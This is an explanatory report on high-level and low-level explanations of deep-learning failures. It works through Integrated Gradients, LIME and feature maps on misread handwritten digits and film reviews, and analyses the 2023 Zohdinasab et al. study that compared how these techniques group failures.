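# High-Level and Low-Level Explanations of Deep-Learning Failures, and Whether People Find Them Useful

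## What counts as a failure, an explanation and a cause

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train the network by feeding it thousands of examples while an algorithm adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs mostly match the right answers. Because nobody writes down rules for the task, no line of code shows why the network made a mistake. Researchers have therefore built a range of methods that produce explanations after the fact. Some mark the pixels or words that mattered most for the output. Others describe the input as a whole, for instance by how slanted a handwritten digit is. Given how many methods exist, researchers have run surprisingly few experiments on whether people find either kind helpful.

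### A misread 5

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and outputs one of the ten digits. Developers train it on one collection of images with known answers, then measure its accuracy on a second collection, the test set, which played no part in training. Suppose the test set contains a 5 with an upper part so round that it almost closes into a loop. A person still sees a 5, but the network outputs 9.

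That image is a failure-inducing input, meaning an input on which a trained network gives a wrong output. Some papers call this a "misbehaviour-inducing input". The example is adapted from *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023), in which software engineering researchers judged explanations of misread 5s. The output is wrong because people read the image as a 5. If the writer had closed the loop completely, the image might be a 9 and the output would not be a failure. Anyone who generates failure-inducing inputs therefore has to check that each one's label is still correct.

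Testers can generate failures in large numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early automatic tester, found thousands of erroneous behaviours in fifteen networks. Many generators change an input a little at a time until the output is wrong. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) reports that finding failures this way is relatively easy, but that researchers have hardly explored how to group them by the features that make the inputs hard. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) observes that generators often alter lighting, texture and objects all at once, so a new failing image doesn't show which change caused the failure.

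The number of failures is a poor guide to how many problems a model has. If 90 out of 100 misread digits have a nearly closed upper part, the 100 failures may be evidence of only a handful of problems, while another 100 could be evidence of dozens. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call failure rates "highly misleading" for this reason when the aim is to compare methods of finding faults. Repairing a model also takes more than a set of failures. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a widely used certificate for software testers, divides debugging into reproducing a failure, diagnosing it and fixing it, and a failing input only helps an engineer with the first step.

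Carmakers also face regulatory requirements. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) explains that safety standards such as ISO 26262 oblige manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures. "The system misjudges the driver's gaze when the head turns far to one side" identifies such a situation, while a list of 300 failing images does not.

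### From single pixels to groups of inputs

A low-level explanation marks raw elements of the input, such as pixels in an image or words in a film review, as important for the output. For the misread 5, it would be a heatmap, which is a copy of the image with certain pixels coloured in, perhaps the ones on the left that round off the upper part and the ones on the right that close it.

A high-level explanation describes a whole input, or a group of inputs, by properties a person can name. For digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues used luminosity (the number of light pixels, which reflects how bold the stroke is), orientation (how far the digit leans) and discontinuity (how broken the stroke is). A high-level explanation of the same 5 would be a short description, such as "bold, upright, unbroken". In their study, Integrated Gradients (IG) and LIME produce low-level explanations, while feature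 maps produce high-level ones.

Low-level and high-level explanations are regions on a scale of granularity, which is how fine or coarse an explanation's units are. These units range from a single pixel to properties shared by many inputs.

| Unit of the explanation | The 5 that the network reads as a 9 | A positive film review that the network reads as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Single element | These particular pixels raised the score for 9 | The word "stupid" raised the score for "negative" |
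| Region | The patch at the upper right raised it | One phrase in the second sentence raised it |
| Named property of the whole input | The stroke is bold and upright | Negative words outnumber positive ones |
| Group of inputs | The network tends to misread 5s with a nearly closed upper part | The network tends to misread warm reviews of grim films |

A region is larger than a pixel but still low-level, because it only gives a location and the person looking at it has to work out what is odd there. Named properties save people that work, but somebody must have thought of each property in advance. For example, a person would probably first mention whether the upper part of a 5 closes. None of the three digit properties measures this, so an explanation built from them cannot include it.

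The group description in the last row of the table also covers what kind of 5 fails, rather than why one particular 5 failed. An engineer can check it against images nobody has tried yet.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation is *plausible* if a person accepts it as a likely reason for the error. The questionnaire that Zohdinasab and colleagues sent out tests plausibility. It showed each expert a misread 5 with the competing explanations and the instruction "Please, select a possible explanation for such a mistake". The expert could choose several explanations or none. Experts could answer by looking at the digit and considering what might fool a reader, without knowing anything about the network.

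An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the network actually relied on. Researchers have long drawn this distinction, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many authors blur it. The paper argues that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

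One alternative is erasure, in which a researcher deletes the elements that a heatmap ranks highest and runs the network again. If the researcher blackens the marked pixels of the 5 and the network still outputs 9, the heatmap was probably wrong about their importance. Erasure has its own assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it. Any test must be able to count against the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. A method fails outright if its heatmaps stay the same after someone scrambles the network's weights, since those heatmaps cannot depend on anything the network learned.

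Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the network's processing, so it loses some information, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is indirect and relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

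An explanation is *useful* if it helps a person predict the network's output, diagnose what is wrong with the network, or repair it. The measure is how much better the person does the task with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can easily be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a fake heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right, and their performance improves. Yet the heatmap reveals nothing about how the classifier reached its output.

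The digit classifier can illustrate the reverse. Suppose the network output 9 because of a faint speck in the corner of the image. A heatmap that marked only the speck would be faithful, but most people would dismiss it as a malfunction. It would fail the questionnaire even though it might be very useful to an engineer.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

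Specialists classify similar tests differently. One popular test gives people an explanation and asks them to predict the model's behaviour from it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, discusses a version of this test under plausibility, while Jacovi and Goldberg class a similar one as a test of faithfulness. The test directly measures whether people can predict the model's behaviour, which is a kind of usefulness. People can score well even when the explanation misdescribes the network, as the punctuation example shows.

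### What would happen if the cause were gone

In ISTQB's terminology for ordinary software testing, a person makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the code or in a document, and the defect may produce a failure when the program runs. The error has a root cause, such as a situation that led the person to make it.

Neural networks fit the scheme badly. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, because someone chose a poor training setting or used an unbalanced training set. Some failures may have no defect behind them at all. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) contrasts deep learning with conventional programs by noting that no classifier is guaranteed to be perfectly accurate, so a single wrong answer is not necessarily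 a sign of a bug. The nearly closed 5 could be such a case, a borderline drawing that a careful human reader would sometimes misread too.

Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. A root cause of a network's failures is therefore the condition that makes the network fail on a set of inputs, and removing that condition would remove the failures. Philosophers call this an interventionist view of causation, in which a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if someone changed the thing in question.

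Showing that a property causes a failure takes more than finding it in all the failing inputs. Suppose a network misreads some 5s as 9s, and all of those 5s lean to the right. If someone straightens them and the network still outputs 9, the lean accompanied the failures but didn't cause them. If someone opens the closed upper part of each 5, changes nothing else, and the network outputs 5, that is good evidence that the closed upper part was the cause. Changing only one property is hard, though. Chen and colleagues try to do this with an image generator, but they acknowledge that adding or removing a person's glasses can also slightly alter the shading or the eyebrows.

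Chen and colleagues also sort properties by whether they bear on the right answer, which affects what it means to call a property a cause. A leaning 5 is still a 5, so lean is irrelevant to the task. If changing an irrelevant property shifts the network's score by more than a set threshold, they call the property spurious, and the network has learned to rely on something it should ignore. The closed upper part of the 5 is relevant, because a 5 that is closed far enough becomes a 9. A network that responds to the closing is using the right property but changing its answer too soon.

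A "cause" can also mean either a trait of the input or a fault in the training data or the network. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels most female doctors as nurses. An engineer who looks through the failing photographs notices that the doctors have long hair, but the fault is a severe gender imbalance in the training set. Both the hair and the imbalance could pass a removal test. Shortening the hair in one photograph might correct its label, but it would not repair the classifier. Retraining on a better balanced set would address the fault and should shrink the whole group of errors.

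Authors use "root cause" for both high-level and low-level explanations. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes root causes as characteristics of the failing images. In a system that checks car seats for occupants, a root cause might be a child seat with a bag in it. An engineer can act on that by retraining with more images of loaded child seats or by adding a radar sensor, without knowing what went wrong inside the network.

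Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, by contrast, use the term for the faults in the network. They estimate the number of faults by clustering similar failing inputs and counting each cluster as one fault. They assume that similar inputs fail for the same reason, which is likely in many cases, but clustering alone cannot establish it. De Vita and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is the wrong output that someone observes, from a fault, which is the underlying defect in the model. The closed upper part of the 5 is instead a condition in the input that may trigger a failure, whether or not the model has a fault.

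Researchers study explanations of failure in several ways. Zohdinasab and colleagues applied high-level and low-level explanations to the same failing inputs, compared how the explanations grouped them, and then showed the explanations to experts, who often accepted none. Other researchers vary the granularity of an explanation and ask people to predict the network's output, or test whether people can tell when a network is wrong. Some create failures with known causes and check whether an automatic grouping recovers them. Others ask people to describe where a model fails and compare the descriptions with the model's actual errors. The most direct test of a proposed cause is to change it and run the network again.

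## How heatmaps, local surrogate models and feature maps explain an input

The three techniques that Zohdinasab and colleagues compared in 2023, IG, LIME and feature maps, require different access to the network. IG requires gradients, which are calculated from the network's internals. LIME only requires running the network on altered copies of the input. The only information a feature map requires from the network is whether each output was right or wrong.

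### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. It fails as a measure of the pixel's importance once the output has levelled off. For example, suppose a network has a single input x, and its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

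Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed IG as a remedy. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. IG then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way. For a digit, this amounts to fading the image in from black. The score of pixel i is

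$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the network's score for one class, such as 9. The input is x, the baseline is x′, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the path. The factor in front of it is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

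An appendix to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has an example small enough to work by hand. For inputs of zero or more, the network computes

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2)$$

The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, and the input is (3, 1), where the output is 1. A point on the path between them is (3α, α), so the expression inside the brackets is 2α − 1. It is negative for the first half of the path, so the output stays at 0 and both gradients are zero. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages over the whole path are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the distances from the baseline, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. IG scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

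A computer can't evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so in practice it averages the gradient over a number of evenly spaced steps. With five steps in the example, three of the five points fall in the second half of the path. The averages are then 0.6 and −0.6, the scores are 1.8 and −0.6, and the total is 1.2 instead of 1. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves in its 2026 appendix that such a gap in the total equals the numerical error in the integral, so developers can use it to detect that they took too few steps. The gap can understate the error in individual scores, though. Here the score of x₁ is 0.3 too high and the score of x₂ is 0.1 too low, so the total is off by only 0.2.

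Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. The 2023 comparison used 50. Larger networks can need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three language models and 1,000 for a fourth.

The main argument for IG is that it satisfies two axioms. *Sensitivity* requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. In the levelled-off example, the plain gradient violates this axiom by giving x a score of zero, while IG gives x the full score of 1. A companion rule requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect on the output. *Implementation invariance* requires identical scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every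 input, even if they compute it differently. The appendix gives a second version of the two-input network that subtracts the 1 at an earlier stage but always produces the same output. IG still gives 1.5 and −0.5 for this version, but the scores from two rival methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, change to 2 and −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a network's faults from an explanation method's. This problem is especially awkward for failures, because an odd heatmap of a misread 5 could mean that the network relied on something odd or that the method produced an artefact. The axioms exclude some artefacts, but they don't single out one correct way of sharing credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first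 input, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that the proofs in IG's favour assume a particular type of method and a particular path.

The baseline is also a choice, and *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. One reason lies in the formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits into the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, the distance is zero and so is the score, whatever the gradient. The digits in this data set are white on black. In a 5 with a nearly closed upper part, the remaining gap is black, so a heatmap with a black baseline cannot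 mark it, even if the network's output depends heavily on it. With a white baseline, the gap could get a nonzero score, but the fully white pixels of the stroke would all get zero.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A network may be too complicated for a simple formula to describe as a whole, but such a formula may closely approximate its behavior near one input. LIME looks for that formula, called a local surrogate model.

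For an image, LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. It then makes many copies of the image with a random selection of regions greyed out and runs the network on each copy. For a text it removes words instead. Copies that are closer to the original count for more, according to the weight

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

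where D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear model, which predicts the network's score by adding up one number for each region that is present. It chooses these numbers, the coefficients, to make the weighted sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. A large positive coefficient means that the region raised the score.

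Suppose the misread 5 has three regions: the upper part, the short stroke that nearly closes it, and the lower curve. The scores below are invented, and σ is set so that each missing region halves the weight.

| Upper part | Closing stroke | Lower curve | Weight | Network's score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 1 | 0.7 |
| present | present | grey | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| present | grey | present | 0.5 | 0.1 |
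| grey | present | present | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| present | grey | grey | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| grey | present | grey | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| grey | grey | present | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| grey | grey | grey | 0.125 | 0.2 |

The fitted coefficients are 0.4 for the upper part, 0.4 for the closing stroke and −0.1 for the lower curve. Readers can check these by hand because the table lists all eight copies. For example, the weighted average score is 0.53 among copies with the upper part and 0.13 among those without it, a difference of 0.4.

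Yet greying out the upper part of the actual image lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.7 to 0.1. The coefficient is smaller because these two regions only raise the score together, and a sum of separate contributions can't express that. The coefficient also depends on σ. It would be 0.3 if all copies counted equally, and would approach 0.6 if only the nearest copies counted. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found the same dependence in artificial data where they knew which features mattered in each part of the input space. With the default setting, LIME mostly picked features that mattered across the whole data set. When they sampled from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide around one of the points, LIME recovered the features that mattered there.

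Two runs on the same input can differ because LIME picks its copies at random. Three regions allow only eight combinations, but 50 regions allow more than a quadrillion, so LIME uses only a sample. With three regions, one run might draw the original and the three copies that each lack one region. The coefficients are then 0.6 for the upper part, 0.6 for the closing stroke and −0.1 for the lower curve. Another run might draw the original, the copy without the upper part, the copy without the lower curve and the copy with only the lower curve. The coefficient for the closing stroke is then 0, and the other two are unchanged. Both models reproduce their four scores exactly, but in the second, the closing stroke has no effect.

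Later experiments only partly support Ribeiro and colleagues' description of LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and found that the top features could change from run to run. With a model of criminal risk scores, however, 50 runs consistently picked the same features. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) notes that when explanations vary, a user can't tell whether the instability comes from LIME or from the model. In the 2023 comparison, LIME gave slightly different explanations every time, with 100 altered copies per digit and 5,000 per film review, while IG's heatmaps were always the same. A user can make LIME's explanations repeatable by fixing the random seed, as *Green LIME* (2025) mentions, but this just hides the variation.

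The choice of regions may matter more than the number of copies. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.43 with the segmentation algorithm Quickshift, 0.79 with another algorithm, SLIC, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid of rectangles. Images cut into fewer regions needed fewer copies before the runs agreed.

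Consistent explanations can still miss what a model relies on if the regions are poorly chosen. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the category, and earlier studies found that models lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents with LIME, using a box around each piece of text as a region. In 15 of them, the code ranked as the most important region. With SLIC's superpixels as the regions, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An engineer who used superpixels on the same network and documents would probably have overlooked the shortcut.

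### Feature maps

To build a feature map, people first choose the properties. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this in *DEEPHYPERION*. Three of them looked at handwritten digits, named the properties that seemed to characterise them, and rated each digit on a five-point scale. Two people rated each of the first 30 images, and the group discussed any ratings that differed by more than one point. They settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then rated another 600 images.

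A program needs a formula for each property to place thousands of images on a feature map. The researchers tried several formulas for each property and kept the one that correlated best with their own ratings.

| Property | Measure | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | *Luminosity*: the number of pixels with a value above 127, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) | 0.67 |
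| Discontinuity | *Moves*: the total distance between consecutive segments of the stroke, which is zero if they all connect | 0.90 |
| Rotation | *Orientation*: the slope of a straight line fitted to all the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | The average angle of the curves that make up the digit | 0.05 |

The researchers dropped smoothness because people often disagreed about it and no formula captured it, though it might have come closest to describing the rounded upper part of the misread 5. They kept orientation, but their measure of it has a correlation of only 0.43 with the human ratings, so it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in them. A person may therefore disagree with a map that shows a digit as leaning left.

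For film reviews, the 2023 comparison used counts of positive words, negative words and verbs. Positive and negative words were identified from a published list, the English Opinion Lexicon, and the number of verbs was a rough indicator of the text's complexity. These counts ignore context, so "stupid" adds to the negative total even in "never stupid".

To assign inputs to cells, the program divides the range of each property into equal intervals. Suppose the luminosity of a set of digits, measured as the number of light pixels, runs from 40 to 240, and the map has five intervals per property. Each interval is 40 wide, so a digit with 130 light pixels goes into the third, which covers 120 to 160. The program repeats this for every property, and the combination of intervals determines the cell. Three properties with five intervals each make 125 possible cells. *Two is Better Than One* (2023),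 which uses the same kind of map to test driving software, gives the example of a cell for all roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.2.

The assignment involves no randomness, so the same inputs always produce the same map. But the boundaries depend on the most extreme inputs. Adding a digit with 440 light pixels to the set above would make each interval 80 wide and move the digit with 130 to the second cell.

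### Filling the map by search

A highly accurate classifier makes too few mistakes on a test set to fill a feature map. DeepHyperion, the tool from the 2021 study, therefore generates new inputs. For each cell in the map, it tries to find an input that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies.

DeepHyperion begins with 900 real images of 5s and converts them into curves shaped by control points. For each image, it computes the properties and a measure of how close the network is to failing. This measure is the network's confidence in 5 minus its highest confidence in any other digit, so a negative value means the network misread the image. Each cell keeps only the image with the lowest value. DeepHyperion then picks a filled cell at random, shifts the control points of its image slightly, and finds the cell where the new image belongs. The new image goes into that cell if the cell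 is empty or if the image already there is further from failure. The tool repeats this until its time runs out, after an hour per run for the digits.

Picking cells at random keeps the search from concentrating on one easy way to fool the network. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran the search 30 times on maps that paired two of the three properties, with each property divided into up to 25 intervals. For every pairing, the search found failures in more than 100 cells on average, more than either of two existing test generators.

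They also calculated a *misbehaviour probability* for each cell, which is the share of the images generated for that cell that the network misread. They highlighted a cell if this probability was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. The second condition screens out cells with too few images. Assuming the usual 95 per cent interval, a cell with five failures out of five would not qualify, because the lower end is about 0.57, but a cell with ten out of ten would.

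All three digit maps had several regions of highlighted cells. The network was very likely to misclassify thin 5s that lean to the left, and thin, broken 5s were also hard to classify. Bold 5s were hard to classify when part of the digit formed a circle, because they can then look like a 6 or a 9. The researchers noticed this by looking at the images in the cells, since the map's axes do not measure circles.

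The figure of 0.8 applies to images that DeepHyperion generated. The tool keeps the images that are closest to failure and alters them slightly to make new ones, which also tend to be close to failure. The same classifier read 99.8 per cent of the ordinary test set correctly, so it could be much less likely to misread a thin, left-leaning 5 written by a real person than the map suggests. Some of the generated failures may also not be real failures, because DeepHyperion checks that the control points stay inside the image but doesn't check whether a person would still see a 5 after many rounds of small changes.

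The researchers also tested a self-driving car in a simulator, where the choice of properties made a large difference. A map based on the number of turns in the road and the sharpest bend had no region where failure was very likely. A clear region appeared when the map used two properties of the car's behaviour, how close it drove to the edge of the lane and how much its steering varied. But the failure was leaving the lane, and a car that drives near the edge is already close to leaving it, so this map describes the failure well but does little to explain it.

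### Where, what and why

A heatmap from IG or LIME can show where the important elements of an input are, but not which of their properties mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Selecting regions of a photograph can't explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

Heatmaps also don't show how the elements work together. Suppose one network multiplies two inputs and another averages them. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, both networks output 1, and IG gives each input a score of 0.5. But changing one input to zero lowers the first network's output to 0 and the second's only to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that IG does not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

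A feature map does name properties, but only those the experts chose. The program computes a description such as "bold, upright, unbroken" from the image alone, without using the network, so a 5 that the network reads correctly gets the same description if it falls in the same cell. The map reflects the network's behaviour only once someone counts how many inputs in a cell the network failed on.

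The 2021 study calls this counting "a form of root-cause analysis", but a cell full of failures shows only a correlation, and the properties that define the cell may merely accompany the real cause. Neither LIME nor a feature map looks inside the network, but LIME removes a region of the input and records how the output changes, while a feature map only sorts the inputs. DeepHyperion does alter the inputs, but moving a control point can change a digit's lean, thickness and shape at once, so engineers need a separate test that changes one property at a time.

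## Do the two levels group the same failures together? The 2023 comparison

IG's heatmap of a digit is a list of 784 scores, one for each pixel, while a feature map describes the same digit with at most three numbers. These can't be compared directly, so Zohdinasab and colleagues compared how the techniques group failures. The two techniques count as similar if the 5s that share a cell of the feature map also have similar heatmaps, and as different if those 5s have many different kinds of heatmap.

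### 250 digits and 250 reviews

The digit classifier misread only 11 of the 5s in the test set. The 2023 comparison also used 239 artificial 5s from two test generators.

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, supplied 35 of them. It shifts the control points of real digits, as DeepHyperion does, and looks for pairs of nearly identical images where the network classifies one correctly and misclassifies the other.

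The other 204 came from Sinvad, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) introduced in *SINVAD*. Sinvad uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an image into a shorter list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into an image. It changes these numbers one at a time and keeps the changes that help the search, such as those that bring the image closer to a wrong output. Because the autoencoder has learned to draw digits, the results mostly look like handwriting rather than static.

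Sinvad therefore accounts for 82 per cent of the digits, and some of these may not be real failures. In a separate test in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), people thought that only 58 per cent of Sinvad's valid images still showed the original 5.

Misclassified reviews were easier to find. The review classifier was 88 per cent accurate and misclassified 1,924 positive reviews in its test set. The 2023 comparison added 663 reviews generated with DeepHyperion and drew 250 at random from the combined 2,587.

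### From heatmaps to clusters

A feature map already groups inputs, since each filled cell is a group. The 2023 comparison used one map for each of the three properties, one for each pair, and one for all three together. It divided each property into five intervals because this made the number of filled cells comparable to the number of heatmap clusters.

Heatmaps need an extra step. The 2023 comparison treated each heatmap as a point, with 784 coordinates for a digit and 10,000 for a review, one for every word in the classifier's vocabulary. It then grouped nearby points with an algorithm called affinity propagation. The algorithm starts with every input as a possible representative of a cluster and repeatedly updates scores for how well each input would represent each of the others, until the set of representatives is stable. Every other input then joins one of them. The user doesn't have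 to choose the number of clusters in advance.

With so many coordinates, almost all points can be far from one another, and the authors worried that this would lead to "degenerate clusters". So they also clustered the heatmaps after projecting them onto a plane with t-SNE, an algorithm that tends to put similar points close together. They computed the projection with inputs from all classes in a "global" version and with inputs from only one class in a "local" version.

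The t-SNE setting perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point. Users commonly choose a value between 5 and 50, but the 2023 comparison used 1 because it gave the most compact and best separated clusters in preliminary runs. This setting may preserve each heatmap's closest neighbour but little of the larger pattern. Because both LIME and t-SNE involve randomness, the comparison repeated its low-level part for a total of ten runs.

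### Gini similarity

MoJo, an existing measure, compares two groupings by counting the steps needed to transform one into the other. It was rejected for the 2023 comparison because it penalises any difference in the number of clusters. The comparison needed a measure that would count the two groupings as very similar if, say, 40 heatmap clusters neatly subdivided five map cells.

Their own measure builds on Gini impurity. For a cluster D from one grouping and another grouping A, the impurity is

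$$GI(D, A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where pᵢ is the share of D's inputs that belong to cluster i of A. The impurity is 0 if all of D's inputs belong to the same cluster of A, and it approaches 1 as they scatter over many. Gini similarity averages the impurity over all the clusters of a grouping B and subtracts the result from 1:

$$GS(B, A) = 1 - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_j GI(B_j, A)$$

The paper has a small example in which A has three clusters and B has four. Eight inputs, arranged as follows, reproduce its numbers.

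| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B1 and B4 each contain failures from only one cluster of A, so their impurity is 0. B2 is split evenly between two clusters, which gives 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. B3 is split one to two, which gives 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 4/9. The average impurity is 0.24, and GS(B, A) is 0.76.

In the other direction, the impurities of A1, A2 and A3 are 4/9, 1/2 and 4/9, so GS(A, B) is about 0.54 (truncated to 0.53 in the paper). The paper always reports the larger of the two values, here 0.76.

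### The scores

For the digits, affinity propagation found 44 clusters among IG's raw heatmaps and an average of 39 among LIME's. After the global projection, the averages were about 19 and 18. The table gives the similarity between these clusters and each feature map. Scores for the local projection differ by at most 0.06.

| Properties in the map | Filled cells | IG, raw | IG, projected | LIME, raw | LIME, projected |
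|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Moves | 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Luminosity | 5 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Moves, orientation | 14 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Luminosity, orientation | 15 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Moves, luminosity | 17 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| All three | 31 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The scores for the reviews cover a narrower range. The lowest is 0.52, between IG's projected heatmaps and the map of positive and negative words. The highest is 0.89, between LIME's raw heatmaps and the map of verb counts.

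Averaged over both data sets and all versions, the similarity to feature maps is 0.65 for IG and 0.64 for LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues call these values "relatively low". They point out that a cluster of 100 inputs would get such a score if 23 of them belonged to a different cluster in the other grouping. They conclude that high-level and low-level techniques group the same failures differently.

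Raw heatmaps almost always scored significantly higher than projected ones. The paper suggests that this is because raw heatmaps retain more information about the properties. The significance test compares repeated runs on the same 250 inputs, so it shows that the difference isn't due to randomness in LIME or t-SNE, but it can't show whether the difference would hold for another set of failures.

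### What unrelated groupings would score

A score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated groupings would score. The paper doesn't give this baseline, and neither does Zohdinasab's 2024 thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, which repeats the comparison with the same numbers. The calculations from here on are this report's own.

Suppose someone draws an input from a heatmap cluster, puts it back and draws again. The purity of the cluster, which is 1 minus its impurity, is the probability that both inputs come from the same map cell. If the cluster contains n inputs, the person draws the same input twice with probability 1/n, and the cells then match automatically. If the inputs differ and the cluster has nothing to do with the map, the cells match with a probability of about

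$$S = \sum_i q_i^2$$

where qᵢ is the share of all 250 inputs in cell i. The expected purity of an unrelated cluster is therefore

$$S + \frac{1 - S}{n}$$

Small clusters and unevenly filled cells both raise this number. With five equally full cells, S is 0.2. If 250 inputs are divided equally among 44 clusters, each cluster has five or six inputs, and unrelated groupings score about 0.34. With 19 clusters, they score about 0.26. Both figures are close to the minimum for five cells, because uneven cells or clusters would raise the expected score.

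Unrelated clusters can score highly when most inputs fall in one cell. If a map has only two filled cells and one holds 90 per cent of the inputs, unrelated clusters score at least 0.82. If it has five, with 90 per cent in one and 2.5 per cent in each of the others, they score about 0.83 with 19 clusters and 0.85 with 44. Such a map is quite possible, because a few digits with extreme values can stretch the intervals so much that most other digits fall into the same one. The paper reports the number of filled cells but not how many inputs each holds.

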